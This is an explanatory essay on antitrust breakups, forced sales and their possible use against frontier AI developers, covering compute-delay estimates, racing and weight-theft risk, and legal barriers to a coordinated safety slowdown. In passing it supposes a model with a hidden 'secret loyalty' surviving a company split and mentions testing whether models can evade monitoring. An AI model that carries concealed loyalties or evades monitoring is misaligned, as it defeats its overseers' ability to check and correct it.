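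In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, whose Windows system ran on more than 90% of personal computers. They accused it of trying to crush the Netscape web browser, which might have let programs run without Windows. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its other software, including Office.

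Splitting Microsoft into a Windows company and an applications company could have raised prices, because separate monopolists selling complementary products may charge more in total than a single owner would. Supporters hoped that an independent owner of Office would adapt it for rival operating systems, which would weaken the Windows monopoly. The breakup order also addressed shared code and common ownership, two problems that recur with software companies. Code used by both businesses would go to the applications company, and the Windows company would get a permanent free licence to it. Bill Gates and other leading shareholders could own shares in only one of the two companies, unlike Rockefeller, who profited from keeping shares in all of Standard Oil's successors.

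In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but overturned the breakup order because the trial judge, Jackson, had refused to hear evidence about the remedy, explained his decision too little, and talked to journalists in secret during the case. The court told his replacement to consider how far Microsoft's unlawful conduct had caused its dominance. It also noted that most earlier breakups had involved companies formed through mergers, while Microsoft had grown mainly as a single business.

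The new administration of George W. Bush dropped the request for a breakup. Under the settlement, Microsoft had to let computer makers install rival browsers and tell competitors how to connect their products to Windows. Microsoft took so long to produce the technical documents that the court extended its supervision until 2011. Some people credit the case with stopping Microsoft from crushing Google while Google was small. That is possible, but we can't observe what Microsoft would have done without the case.

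### The sceptical case

In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), Robert Crandall compared prices, output and market shares before and after the best-known breakups and forced sales. He found very little evidence that they had increased competition or lowered prices, except in the AT&T case. Even there, he argued, regulators could have achieved the same result by making the local companies connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

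Canada's experience gives some support to Crandall's argument about AT&T. Canada opened long-distance calls to competition in 1992 without breaking up its telephone companies, and prices fell there too. But American regulators had struggled for years to make AT&T treat rivals fairly while it still owned the local networks, and an equal-access rule is easier to enforce on a company that has nothing to gain from breaking it.

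Crandall's comparisons can't show what would have happened without a breakup. Standard Oil's market share was shrinking before 1911, so neither a continued decline nor high prices can establish whether the court helped. Crandall looked mainly at prices and output, while the newer studies count patents and citations. Both could be right, since a breakup might lead to more invention without lowering prices for years.

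The three studies on innovation are also limited because each covers a single famous episode. In all three, the company held a very large store of technology that outsiders could use once a barrier was removed, so the studies offer much less guidance about a company whose rivals already have similar technology.

### Why judges prefer to give orders

Judges usually choose a behavioural remedy, which requires a company to act differently but leaves it whole. The judge can change the order if it works badly, but a divided company is hard to put back together. The defendant's engineers also know its products far better than the judge does, and can plausibly warn that a split would damage those products.

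Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion for this in 2021. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and possibly its Android operating system later. He refused both requests in September 2025. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that Google had not used either product to impose its illegal restrictions and that the government had "overreached". He added that judges should approach remedies with "a healthy dose of humility", because they must predict the future of industries they don't know well.

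The growth of chatbots also influenced Mehta. No witness at the first trial had described them as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors for six years. He let Google keep paying for default positions, because banning the payments would probably have hurt the browser and phone companies that depend on the money.

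The government made its fullest argument for a breakup in its other case against Google, over the software that sells advertising space on websites. Publishers manage this space with a program called an ad server and auction it on an exchange. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised both markets. Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* (2025) explains that publishers had to use Google's ad server to get the main features of its exchange, AdX. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning ad, and sell the rest of the ad server later if competition had not returned.

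The Department of Justice argued that no order could list every way to cheat in advance. Google could change its auction software in ways that outsiders would struggle to detect, and even a good order could fail if enforcement came late. The government and a busy court would have to keep supervising a highly technical business, and the court would struggle to keep up with changes in the market. Google would have no reason to favour AdX if it no longer owned it. The department also argued that rivals would not invest, and publishers would not switch, while they expected Google to find a new way to exclude competitors. It quoted the Supreme Court's description of divestiture as the "surer, cleaner remedy". All but one of the industry witnesses from outside Google agreed that competition would not return if Google kept both products.

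Google described the same testimony differently, saying that all the government's fact witnesses had accepted that its proposed rules would restore competition if Google followed them. The two accounts are compatible, because the witnesses could accept this and still doubt that Google would follow the rules. The Current reported that the government's lawyer predicted the company would "test boundaries every step of the way".

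On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals. PPC Land (2026) reported four practical objections:

- No buyer was obvious, since a purchase by a company like Microsoft would raise competition concerns of its own.
- The market would change too much during a sale that might take three to five years.
- Appeals would delay the sale further.
- Small publishers that use the ad server for free might suffer.

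The judge wrote in her opinion, unsealed two weeks later, that a breakup was "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She also thought AI might transform the industry before a breakup was finished.

The objection about buyers applies to a sale, but not to a breakup in which shareholders receive the new company's shares, as they did with Standard Oil and AT&T. However, AdX depends heavily on the rest of Google, so it would first have had to become a business that could survive alone. The objection about delay is stronger. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, Brinkema pointed out at the closing arguments that rules of conduct could take effect during an appeal but a sale probably could not. A judge who expects years of appeals may therefore choose a weaker remedy that starts sooner.

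Brinkema's rules are still demanding. Google must connect its ad server and its ad exchange, AdX, to Prebid, an open-source bidding program. It must also send real-time bids from AdX to rival ad servers, and it may not favour itself in bidding. The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief". Even a complete breakup would have removed only a small part of Google's parent company, Alphabet, because the whole ad-tech business brought in about 8% of Alphabet's revenue.

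The European Commission reached the opposite conclusion about much the same conduct. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 and took the view that only a partial sale would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). When Brinkema ruled a year later, the Commission had not ordered such a sale.

### Meta wins because its market had changed

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 and asked a court to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. The FTC argued that Meta had bought its most dangerous rivals instead of competing with them. Both had once been separate companies, so the case avoided the problem of where to divide a business that had always been whole.

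Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, so he did not consider a remedy. The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, not just when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which excluded TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg found that people had largely stopped using Meta's apps that way. Americans spent only about 17% of their Facebook time and about 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. When TikTok or YouTube became unavailable, many users switched to Meta's apps, which suggested that they competed with Meta.

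If a court finds that the market has changed, a company can keep what it gained from an old purchase, even if that purchase was anticompetitive at the time. The ruling also shows that these cases depend heavily on the market definition, which may fit the company's business when the government sues but no longer fit it at trial.

### Where the appeals stand

The government can still reverse some of these results, but at the start of December 2026 it was not asking any appeals court to order the sale of Chrome.

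| Case | What the government wanted sold | Trial court's decision | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Chrome, and possibly Android | Illegal monopoly, no sale (September 2025) | Google is appealing against the ruling and the remedies; the government wants a ban on default payments |
| Meta | Instagram and WhatsApp | No monopoly proved (November 2025) | The FTC appealed in January 2026 |
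| Google ad tech | AdX, and possibly the ad server | Illegal monopoly, no sale (September 2026) | Google is appealing; the Justice Department said in September that it was considering its options |

In the search case, both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google says it won customers with a better product and wants the whole ruling overturned. The two sides also disagree about how to carry out Mehta's order. In October Google accused the government of demanding measures that went beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The government had warned about this kind of continuing supervision in the ad tech case.

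Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that all three attempts to break up a major technology company have failed. Monopoly trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come, and the appeal over Google's default payments could affect rulings in those cases. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) argues that Judge Mehta should have first decided what would restore competition, and weighed the harm to other businesses only when choosing between remedies that would all work. If the appeals court agrees, a judge who found that only a breakup would restore competition could no longer refuse it to spare the company's partners.

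## Breaking up an AI developer

None of the five frontier developers clearly has a monopoly, so an American court would probably have no grounds to break one up. Congress could remove this obstacle by law. But an AI developer is also unusually hard to weaken by breaking it up, because each successor could start with a complete copy of the same model.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

In a natural monopoly, one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, then

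*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Railways are the usual example of a natural monopoly, since laying track is expensive and running one more train on it is cheap. Breaking up such a monopoly wastes money, because each successor has to pay for its own track and one may eventually drive out the others. Governments have often left these companies whole and regulated their prices instead.

The law scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman think AI has similar features. Training a leading model is expensive, but answering one more question is cheap. A popular model also collects more user data, which can help its developer improve it and attract still more users. Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to act before a monopolist becomes strong enough to resist. Their options include regulating prices and quality, funding competitors, building a public alternative and making the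 companies' governance more democratic.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give four main reasons to disagree:

- **Followers catch up cheaply.** OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a much better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research that led up to it.
- **Training costs are small compared with demand.** They suppose that a $1 billion training run and $5 billion of running costs can bring in more than $10 billion of revenue. A market like that has room for several companies.
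- **User data matters less than it did.** Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. This requires well-designed problems more than it requires users.
- **Customers want different things.** Some prefer one model for writing code and another for mathematics, and may pay for both.

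Prices have also fallen. OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) in early 2025, and its successor, a better model, cost $1.25 that August.

Evidence from later in 2026 supports the claim that the lead changes hands. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the capabilities index with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and two months later Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record. The argument about training costs holds up less well. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and it now spends more than twenty times as much in a single quarter. Much of that pays for serving customers, so it isn't all a barrier to entry. But a newcomer would need to raise far more than $1 billion to take the lead rather than follow a few months behind.

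Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, doubt that turnover among leading AI developers protects anyone. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has a monopolist's power for a few months after a major release. Small leads could then grow into lasting ones, especially if models become better than people at improving models. Goldstein and Salib see temporary profits as the reward that pays for innovation. They think that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, the best response might be to do nothing for now.

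Goldstein and Salib are more convincing about prices than about power. They imagine four AI companies in 2045, each with annual revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin that fierce competition keeps at about 1%. None has market power, but Goldstein and Salib still call them "immensely powerful". Competition law would give a court no reason to break up any of them.

### Whether a court would find a monopolist

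The answer depends partly on which market the government chooses. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures on what businesses spent in 2025 to use models through an API, which lets one company's software call another company's model. Anthropic received 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. OpenAI's share was about half at the end of 2023.

The squares of those four shares add up to about 2,830. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, which supports concerns about concentration. But that test helps officials decide whether to block a merger. In a monopoly case, the government has to show that one company dominates. Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1945 ruling that 90% of a market was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough, so Anthropic's 40% would probably not be enough either.

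OpenAI looks more dominant among consumers, since ChatGPT still had about 65% of chatbot traffic in January 2026. But that share is weak evidence of monopoly power because rivals have reduced it so quickly. The FTC lost its case against Meta partly because the market had changed by the time of the ruling, and the chatbot market is changing faster than social networking did.

The government would also have to prove unlawful conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2004 that companies have no duty to help their rivals, with narrow exceptions, so refusing to supply a competitor usually wouldn't qualify. A case could be stronger if a developer bought its closest competitors or signed exclusive contracts for chips. On the evidence of late 2026, though, a breakup would probably need a new statute.

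### Splitting one developer in two

Suppose such a statute existed, and a court used it to split OpenAI into two equal companies. At the end of 2025, the main assets would have divided like this:

| Asset | What each half gets | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, code and training data | A complete copy | Both halves inherit any hidden flaw |
| Compute | About 0.87 million H100 equivalents, mostly rented | Cloud companies may refuse to divide their contracts |
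| Staff | Whoever chooses to join | The best researchers may all choose the same half |
| Customers | About half | They can easily move to the other half, which has the same model |
| Owners | The same shareholders, unless the court forbids it | The halves have less reason to compete |

Each half would still have had more compute than SpaceXAI. Customers would probably gain at first, because two companies selling identical products tend to compete hard on price.

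Neither half would lose any capability on the first day, but both would take longer to build their next model. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a company with half the compute can train the same model after a delay of

*t* = ln 2 / ln *g*

At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, the breakup would set each half back by 0.39 years, or about 4.6 months. The setback would be 7.6 months at a threefold gain and 3.8 months at a ninefold gain. The setback is therefore roughly as long as the gap between the best closed and open-weight models in early 2026.

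Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that compute limits developers differently than this formula assumes. He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If chips run at 40% of their rated speed, half of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about five days. Each half of a divided Anthropic could therefore still train a frontier model, but it would have less compute for serving customers and for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

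The 4.6 months leaves out this slowdown in research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress in algorithms ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a split halves both labour and compute, each new company improves its algorithms half as fast and falls steadily further behind where the undivided company would have been. The table applies this model to the sixfold rate and gives the delay in months.

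| What happens after the split | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each half learns enough from others to keep improving at the old rate | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Each half hires back to full strength but has half the research compute | 4.6 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Each half has half the research staff and half the research compute | 4.6 | 10.6 | 16.6 |

Growth in compute, by contrast, shortens the estimated delay. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If a company's compute quadruples every year while its algorithms become six times as efficient, the combined improvement is 24-fold. Losing half its compute would then set it back only ln 2 / ln 24 of a year, or 2.6 months. This assumes that investors and cloud companies would let both halves grow as fast as the original company, which they might not.

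Some algorithms also work better in larger training runs. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain from them, plus less than another tenfold from innovations it didn't test. One possible reason for the gap is that many of the benefits appear only in large training runs.

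Some algorithms improve efficiency more at larger scales, so a company that lost half its compute would benefit less from them, but this effect is probably minor. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the benefit rises steadily in between, halving the compute reduces it by about 7%, which adds only about two weeks to the company's delay.

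The biggest unknown is where the staff would go. No court can order researchers to work for a particular company, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining competitors. In 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together. If most of the researchers chose the same half, the breakup would leave one frontier developer and one company selling an ageing model. The researchers' knowledge also matters more than it used to. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The difference in scores came mostly from reinforcement learning, and the people who know how to do it well could take that knowledge to whichever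 half they joined.

### Whether more developers would make the world safer

People who want more developers mainly fear that a single company would control frontier AI. Outsiders would also have nothing to compare that company's claims with. Independent competitors can expose one another's failures, give governments another supplier, and hire employees who resign in protest.

A breakup makes the resulting companies less independent of each other than it seems to. Because both would start with the same weights, any secret loyalty in the original model would be in both copies. If the original company had been a year ahead of its competitors, both new companies would still be many months ahead. Two companies that can watch each other are probably safer than one, but they would take time to become really different.

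The main argument against breaking up an AI developer is that more competitors could make racing more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first, each of which can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, adding teams can increase the risk of disaster, and so can hostility between them. More surprisingly, knowing how far ahead or behind they are can also lead teams to take more risks.

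In the model, the first team to finish wins almost everything, which gives each team a strong reason to gamble. Rivals that can catch up in a few months have less reason to gamble, though they may still rush. The race is also well under way, and splitting one of five American developers would probably make less difference than creating the first competitor to a monopolist, especially with Chinese developers close behind.

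With more developers, there are also more places from which someone could steal a dangerous model. Suppose each company has a 5% chance per year of having its model weights stolen, and the thefts are independent.

| Companies with a dangerous model | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 6 | 26.5% |

How much a breakup raises the security risk depends on whether rivals already have an equally dangerous model. Going from five companies with such a model to six adds about four percentage points to the risk, while splitting the only company that has one almost doubles it. The true increase could be larger, because each half would have a smaller security team and the separation would involve copying weights to new machines. A court could reduce this risk by making the halves share a secure data centre until each had passed an outside security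 inspection.

Some people argue that concentration is less dangerous than competition. A developer with a long lead has time to stop and fix a problem, while one whose rivals are close behind may lose its position if it stops. A government would also have fewer companies to inspect. This argument assumes that the leader would use its lead for safety, which outsiders would find hard to check. A government can at least try to slow down several competing companies, but it may never recover from letting one become too powerful to control.

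The research on AT&T and IG Farben suggests that breakups can speed up innovation. Economists usually count that as a benefit of competition, but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would count it as a drawback.

A breakup is hard to justify while five developers are within months of one another. The case would be much stronger if one of them pulled far ahead, but a court would then need to act quickly and protect the model weights during the separation.

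### How competition law gets in the way of a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and spend more effort on safety. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, so he asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported the proposals the same day. Altman added that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for a waiver before starting work.

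Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled safety.

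To win, the subscribers would have to prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully adopt the same policy if each decides on its own, and four executives who praise an idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything. But if a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not be a valid defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a defence by an association of engineers that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition is dangerous. Congress can restrict competition for that reason, which is why an exemption matters.

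Political support for an exemption is uncertain. Some senators have sought one and others have opposed it, while President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Critics reasonably worry that companies allowed to meet about safety could also discuss prices or how to keep newcomers out. A narrow exemption could cover only discussions of test results, security threats and the conditions for pausing, and require a government official to attend and a record to be published.

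Without one, the companies can try to slow down separately. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each developer adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. A developer would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but thinks loss alone would miss the gains from reinforcement learning. He would add a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks in late November. Separate commitments carry less legal risk than a joint promise, but each company can drop its own whenever a competitor gets ahead.

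A breakup would make it harder to pause AI development. The law treats one company as a single actor, so its managers can decide to pause all its projects. Once a court has split the company, the same decision requires an agreement between competitors. Going from five developers to six also increases the number of pairs that have to trust each other from ten to fifteen.

The judge could solve part of the problem by writing an exception into the breakup order that lets the two halves share safety findings and warn each other about attacks. The exception wouldn't cover their talks with other developers. If the government required every developer to pause, most of the legal difficulty would be avoided, because the companies would be obeying a law and not a private agreement.

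### Neutrality and access rules

A legislature could also leave a developer whole and restrict how it treats the businesses that depend on it. Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule modelled on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The rule would bar an AI developer from unreasonably giving similar customers different prices, speeds or quality of service, and from favouring its own products or companies it has invested in.

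The case for neutrality rules is based on Windsurf, a company whose programming assistant ran on an Anthropic model by default. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to its models. Anthropic's executives said they didn't want to help their main competitor, but Anthropic also sells its own programming assistant, Claude Code. Neutrality rules could also prevent less visible discrimination. OpenAI's investment fund owns part of Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models in its software for lawyers. OpenAI therefore has a reason to give Harvey faster service than Harvey's competitors, and a regulator could look for this in OpenAI's records of prices and response times.

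A neutrality rule is much easier to introduce than a breakup, and a legislature can repeal it if it works badly. But it could conflict with safety. A developer may have good reason to give a model with dangerous hacking skills only to trusted security teams. It may also want to stop a rival from training a copycat model on its answers. Ramzanali and Rajan would ban only unreasonable discrimination, and they accept that developers can refuse criminals and limit spammers. A regulator would still have to judge whether a developer that cited safety was protecting the public or shutting out a competitor, and would need technical staff with access to the evidence.

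The rule also wouldn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own research. Extending the rule to these models could force the developer to release them before testing was finished. Amodei has proposed a different limit, under which developers would wait a set number of days after training before using a frontier-advancing model for AI research. That would slow the process that might turn a small lead into a permanent one, but outsiders could check compliance only with access to the company's internal systems.

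Narechania and Sitaraman suggest imposing stronger duties by regulating developers like electricity companies, which would let officials set prices and standards. Goldstein and Salib reply that this would be a disaster, because nobody can predict which research will succeed and officials would end up choosing which to pursue. Their objection is strong against controls on prices and product quality but weaker against safety standards, which don't require officials to guess which method will produce the best model.

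A legislature could also make a developer license its weights to competitors, as AT&T had to license its patents in 1956. That might spread the benefits of AI quickly, but every licensee would be another company from which the weights could leak or be stolen. Access through an API is safer because the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer who causes harm. But it leaves the developer in control, so the neutrality rule would need penalties large enough to deter a company with billions in quarterly revenue. Repeated violations could give a later court evidence, which courts lack today, that orders to behave differently had failed.

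## Forcing owners to sell

A forced sale takes an asset from its owner, usually in exchange for money, and can happen without proof of a monopoly. Some campaigners want Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the largest cloud companies, to sell their large stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. But OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts to spend far more on these companies' cloud services than the companies invested in them, and selling the shares would leave those contracts in place.

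### How a forced sale works

A government that forces a sale has five jobs, and outsiders can often see when one is going wrong.

| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Name the asset | The package leaves out something the business needs | The buyer depends on the seller for supplies, software or staff |
| Set a deadline | Buyers wait for the price to fall, or the owner bets on an extension | No signed agreement by the halfway point, then repeated extensions |
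| Approve the buyer | The buyer is too weak, or too close to the seller | Heavy borrowing, little experience, investors in common with the seller |
| Keep the business running | The seller stops investing, and staff and customers leave | Resignations, late products, falling sales |
| Cut the remaining ties | The seller stays on as lender, supplier or licensor | "Temporary" contracts that both sides keep renewing |

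Regulators often order the owner to run the business separately, under an independent monitor, until the sale. They may also let a trustee sell the business if the owner misses the deadline.

A deadline weakens the seller's bargaining position. Suppose a business is worth $40 billion to its owner and $50 billion to the only possible buyer. In a voluntary sale, two equally skilled bargainers would settle halfway, at $45 billion. If the owner has to sell or close, the business is worth nothing to him unsold, so the halfway price falls to $25 billion. A second bidder who valued the business at $45 billion would push the price back up to at least $45 billion. A government that forces a sale and accepts only one buyer therefore gives that buyer a large discount.

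### Banks and electricity companies

The Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, gave American banks a year to choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities (selling new shares and bonds on behalf of companies). Thousands of banks had failed, and Senate hearings had exposed large banks that sold bad securities to their own customers. The Act applied to every bank, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

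Most of the large banks closed or sold their securities businesses. J.P. Morgan kept its deposit business, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley, which handled about a quarter of new securities issues in its first full year. Ron Chernow recounts in *The House of Morgan* (1990) that J.P. Morgan's partners put up most of the new firm's capital by buying non-voting shares. The two firms were legally separate, but Morgan Stanley began with J.P. Morgan's people, clients and money.

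The benefits are hard to measure. Far fewer banks failed in the following decades, but the same Act created federal deposit insurance, which probably explains more of the improvement. In 1994 the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan found that securities underwritten by commercial banks before the Act had defaulted less often than similar ones underwritten by investment banks. That weakens the argument that banks had systematically cheated their customers.

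The separation weakened over time because the Act barred banks only from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in securities. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let bank affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from underwriting, and by 1997 it had raised the limit to 25%. In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurer that owned a securities firm. Congress repealed the main restrictions the next year.

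The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 was more ambitious. A few holding companies controlled most of America's private electricity supply through layers of subsidiaries. Suppose half a company's shares are enough to control it, and three holding companies stand between an investor and a utility worth $100 million. He buys half of the top company, which owns half of the next, and so on down to the utility. His own share of the utility is only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so he controls it with about $6 million. Holding companies also charged their utilities inflated fees for engineering and management. When Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, many small investors lost their savings.

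The Act required each holding company to remove unnecessary layers and, with a few exceptions, shrink to a single connected system. Owners submitted their own plans to the Securities and Exchange Commission for approval, and many gave subsidiaries' shares to their own shareholders. The number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958.

This took two decades, partly because owners fought the main provision in court until the Supreme Court upheld it in 1946. Utilities had also lobbied against the bill with thousands of telegrams to Congress, many of them forged. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

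Two of the Act's provisions would be useful for AI. It presumed that anyone with 10% of a utility's votes controlled it, but let the Commission look for a "controlling influence" below that threshold. It also limited what holding companies could charge their utilities for services, so an owner couldn't extract profits through a contract instead of a dividend.

### What buyers need to survive

When two competitors merge, regulators often make them sell some of the business where they overlap. The FTC has twice checked what happened afterwards.

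| What the companies sold | FTC study of 1999 | FTC study of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| An ongoing business | 19 of 22 sales succeeded | All succeeded |
| Selected assets, such as a factory or a brand | 9 of 15 succeeded | About 70% succeeded |

The earlier study tested whether the buyer was operating successfully in the market, while the later one tested whether competition had stayed at or returned to its previous level. Both support selling a complete business. According to a summary of the later study by the FTC (2017), the agency also began to insist more often on an "upfront buyer", one that it approves before the merger goes ahead. This requirement shortens the period of weaker competition and proves that somebody wants the assets.

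The agency was judging its own work, largely through interviews. The later study also covered only orders from 2006 to 2012. The law firm Hughes Hubbard points out that the study therefore missed two sales, required as conditions of mergers by Hertz and Albertsons, whose buyers went bankrupt within a year. One buyer was Haggen, a grocery chain with 18 stores that agreed to buy 146 more. Regulators had approved Haggen in advance, but it couldn't manage the expansion, and Albertsons bought back some of the stores.

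By this standard, a shareholding in a listed AI developer is the easiest to sell, because the company carries on as before. A laboratory inside a larger company is much harder to sell. Google DeepMind uses Google's chips, data centres and products, so a buyer would get something more like a package of selected assets and would need years of help from Google. Similar difficulties helped to persuade a judge not to make Google sell its advertising exchange.

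### TikTok's new owners

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to give up control of TikTok's American business. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could get Americans' data from ByteDance or influence what they saw on TikTok. If ByteDance refused, the law would forbid app stores and hosting companies to support TikTok. One court rejected ByteDance's claim that the law was a bill of attainder, and the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge two days before the deadline.

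TikTok went offline for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, although the statute allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026) reports that the deal closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline and 21 months after the statute became law. Forrester's *TikTok Seals The Deal With New US Joint Venture* takes the app's survival as proof of how embedded it is in American culture. A government that threatened to switch off a popular chatbot would also struggle to carry out the threat.

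TechInformed gives the ownership of the new company:

| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| Oracle, an American software and cloud company | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American private equity firm | 15% |
| MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance kept a stake just under 20%, the level the statute treats as a sign of foreign control. ByteDance and affiliates of its investors together own half of the company. Ownership therefore changed less than the word "sale" suggests, though this doesn't amount to Chinese control, because many of those investors are American firms.

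ByteDance also kept commercial ties. It licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company, which retrains it on American data, and ByteDance still controls the businesses that run advertising and online shopping on the app. Axios reported that the new company is responsible for data protection, the algorithm's security and content moderation. The statute prohibits an "operational relationship" after the sale, including cooperation on the algorithm, but leaves it to the president to decide whether a deal qualifies.

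Fortune compares the result to "Project Texas", a plan ByteDance had offered before the statute. That plan would have kept American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine the code. Oracle was a partner in it too, and the main difference is who owns the shares.

*Oracle and Silver Lake lead $14 billion rescue of TikTok US operations* (Çelebi, 2026) reports that the deal was worth $14 billion. That is low for an app with 200 million American users, although the price didn't include everything TikTok does in the country. The bargaining example would also lead us to expect a low price when a seller faces a ban and the government accepts only one group of buyers.

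### Who has a stake in whom

Cloud and chip companies have invested in AI developers, lent them money and signed them up as customers, often in the same deal.

| Investor and developer | Shares or loans | Contracts beside them |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% | $250 billion of spending on Microsoft's cloud; use of OpenAI's technology until 2032; a share of revenue until 2030 |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.7%, without votes | At least $121.3 billion of spending with Google |
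| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.7%, without votes | At least $110 billion of spending on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion invested | At least $44.9 billion of spending on Microsoft's cloud |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $10 billion invested | Makes many of the chips that Anthropic rents |
| Broadcom and Anthropic | Up to $42 billion in loans | Leases chips to Anthropic |

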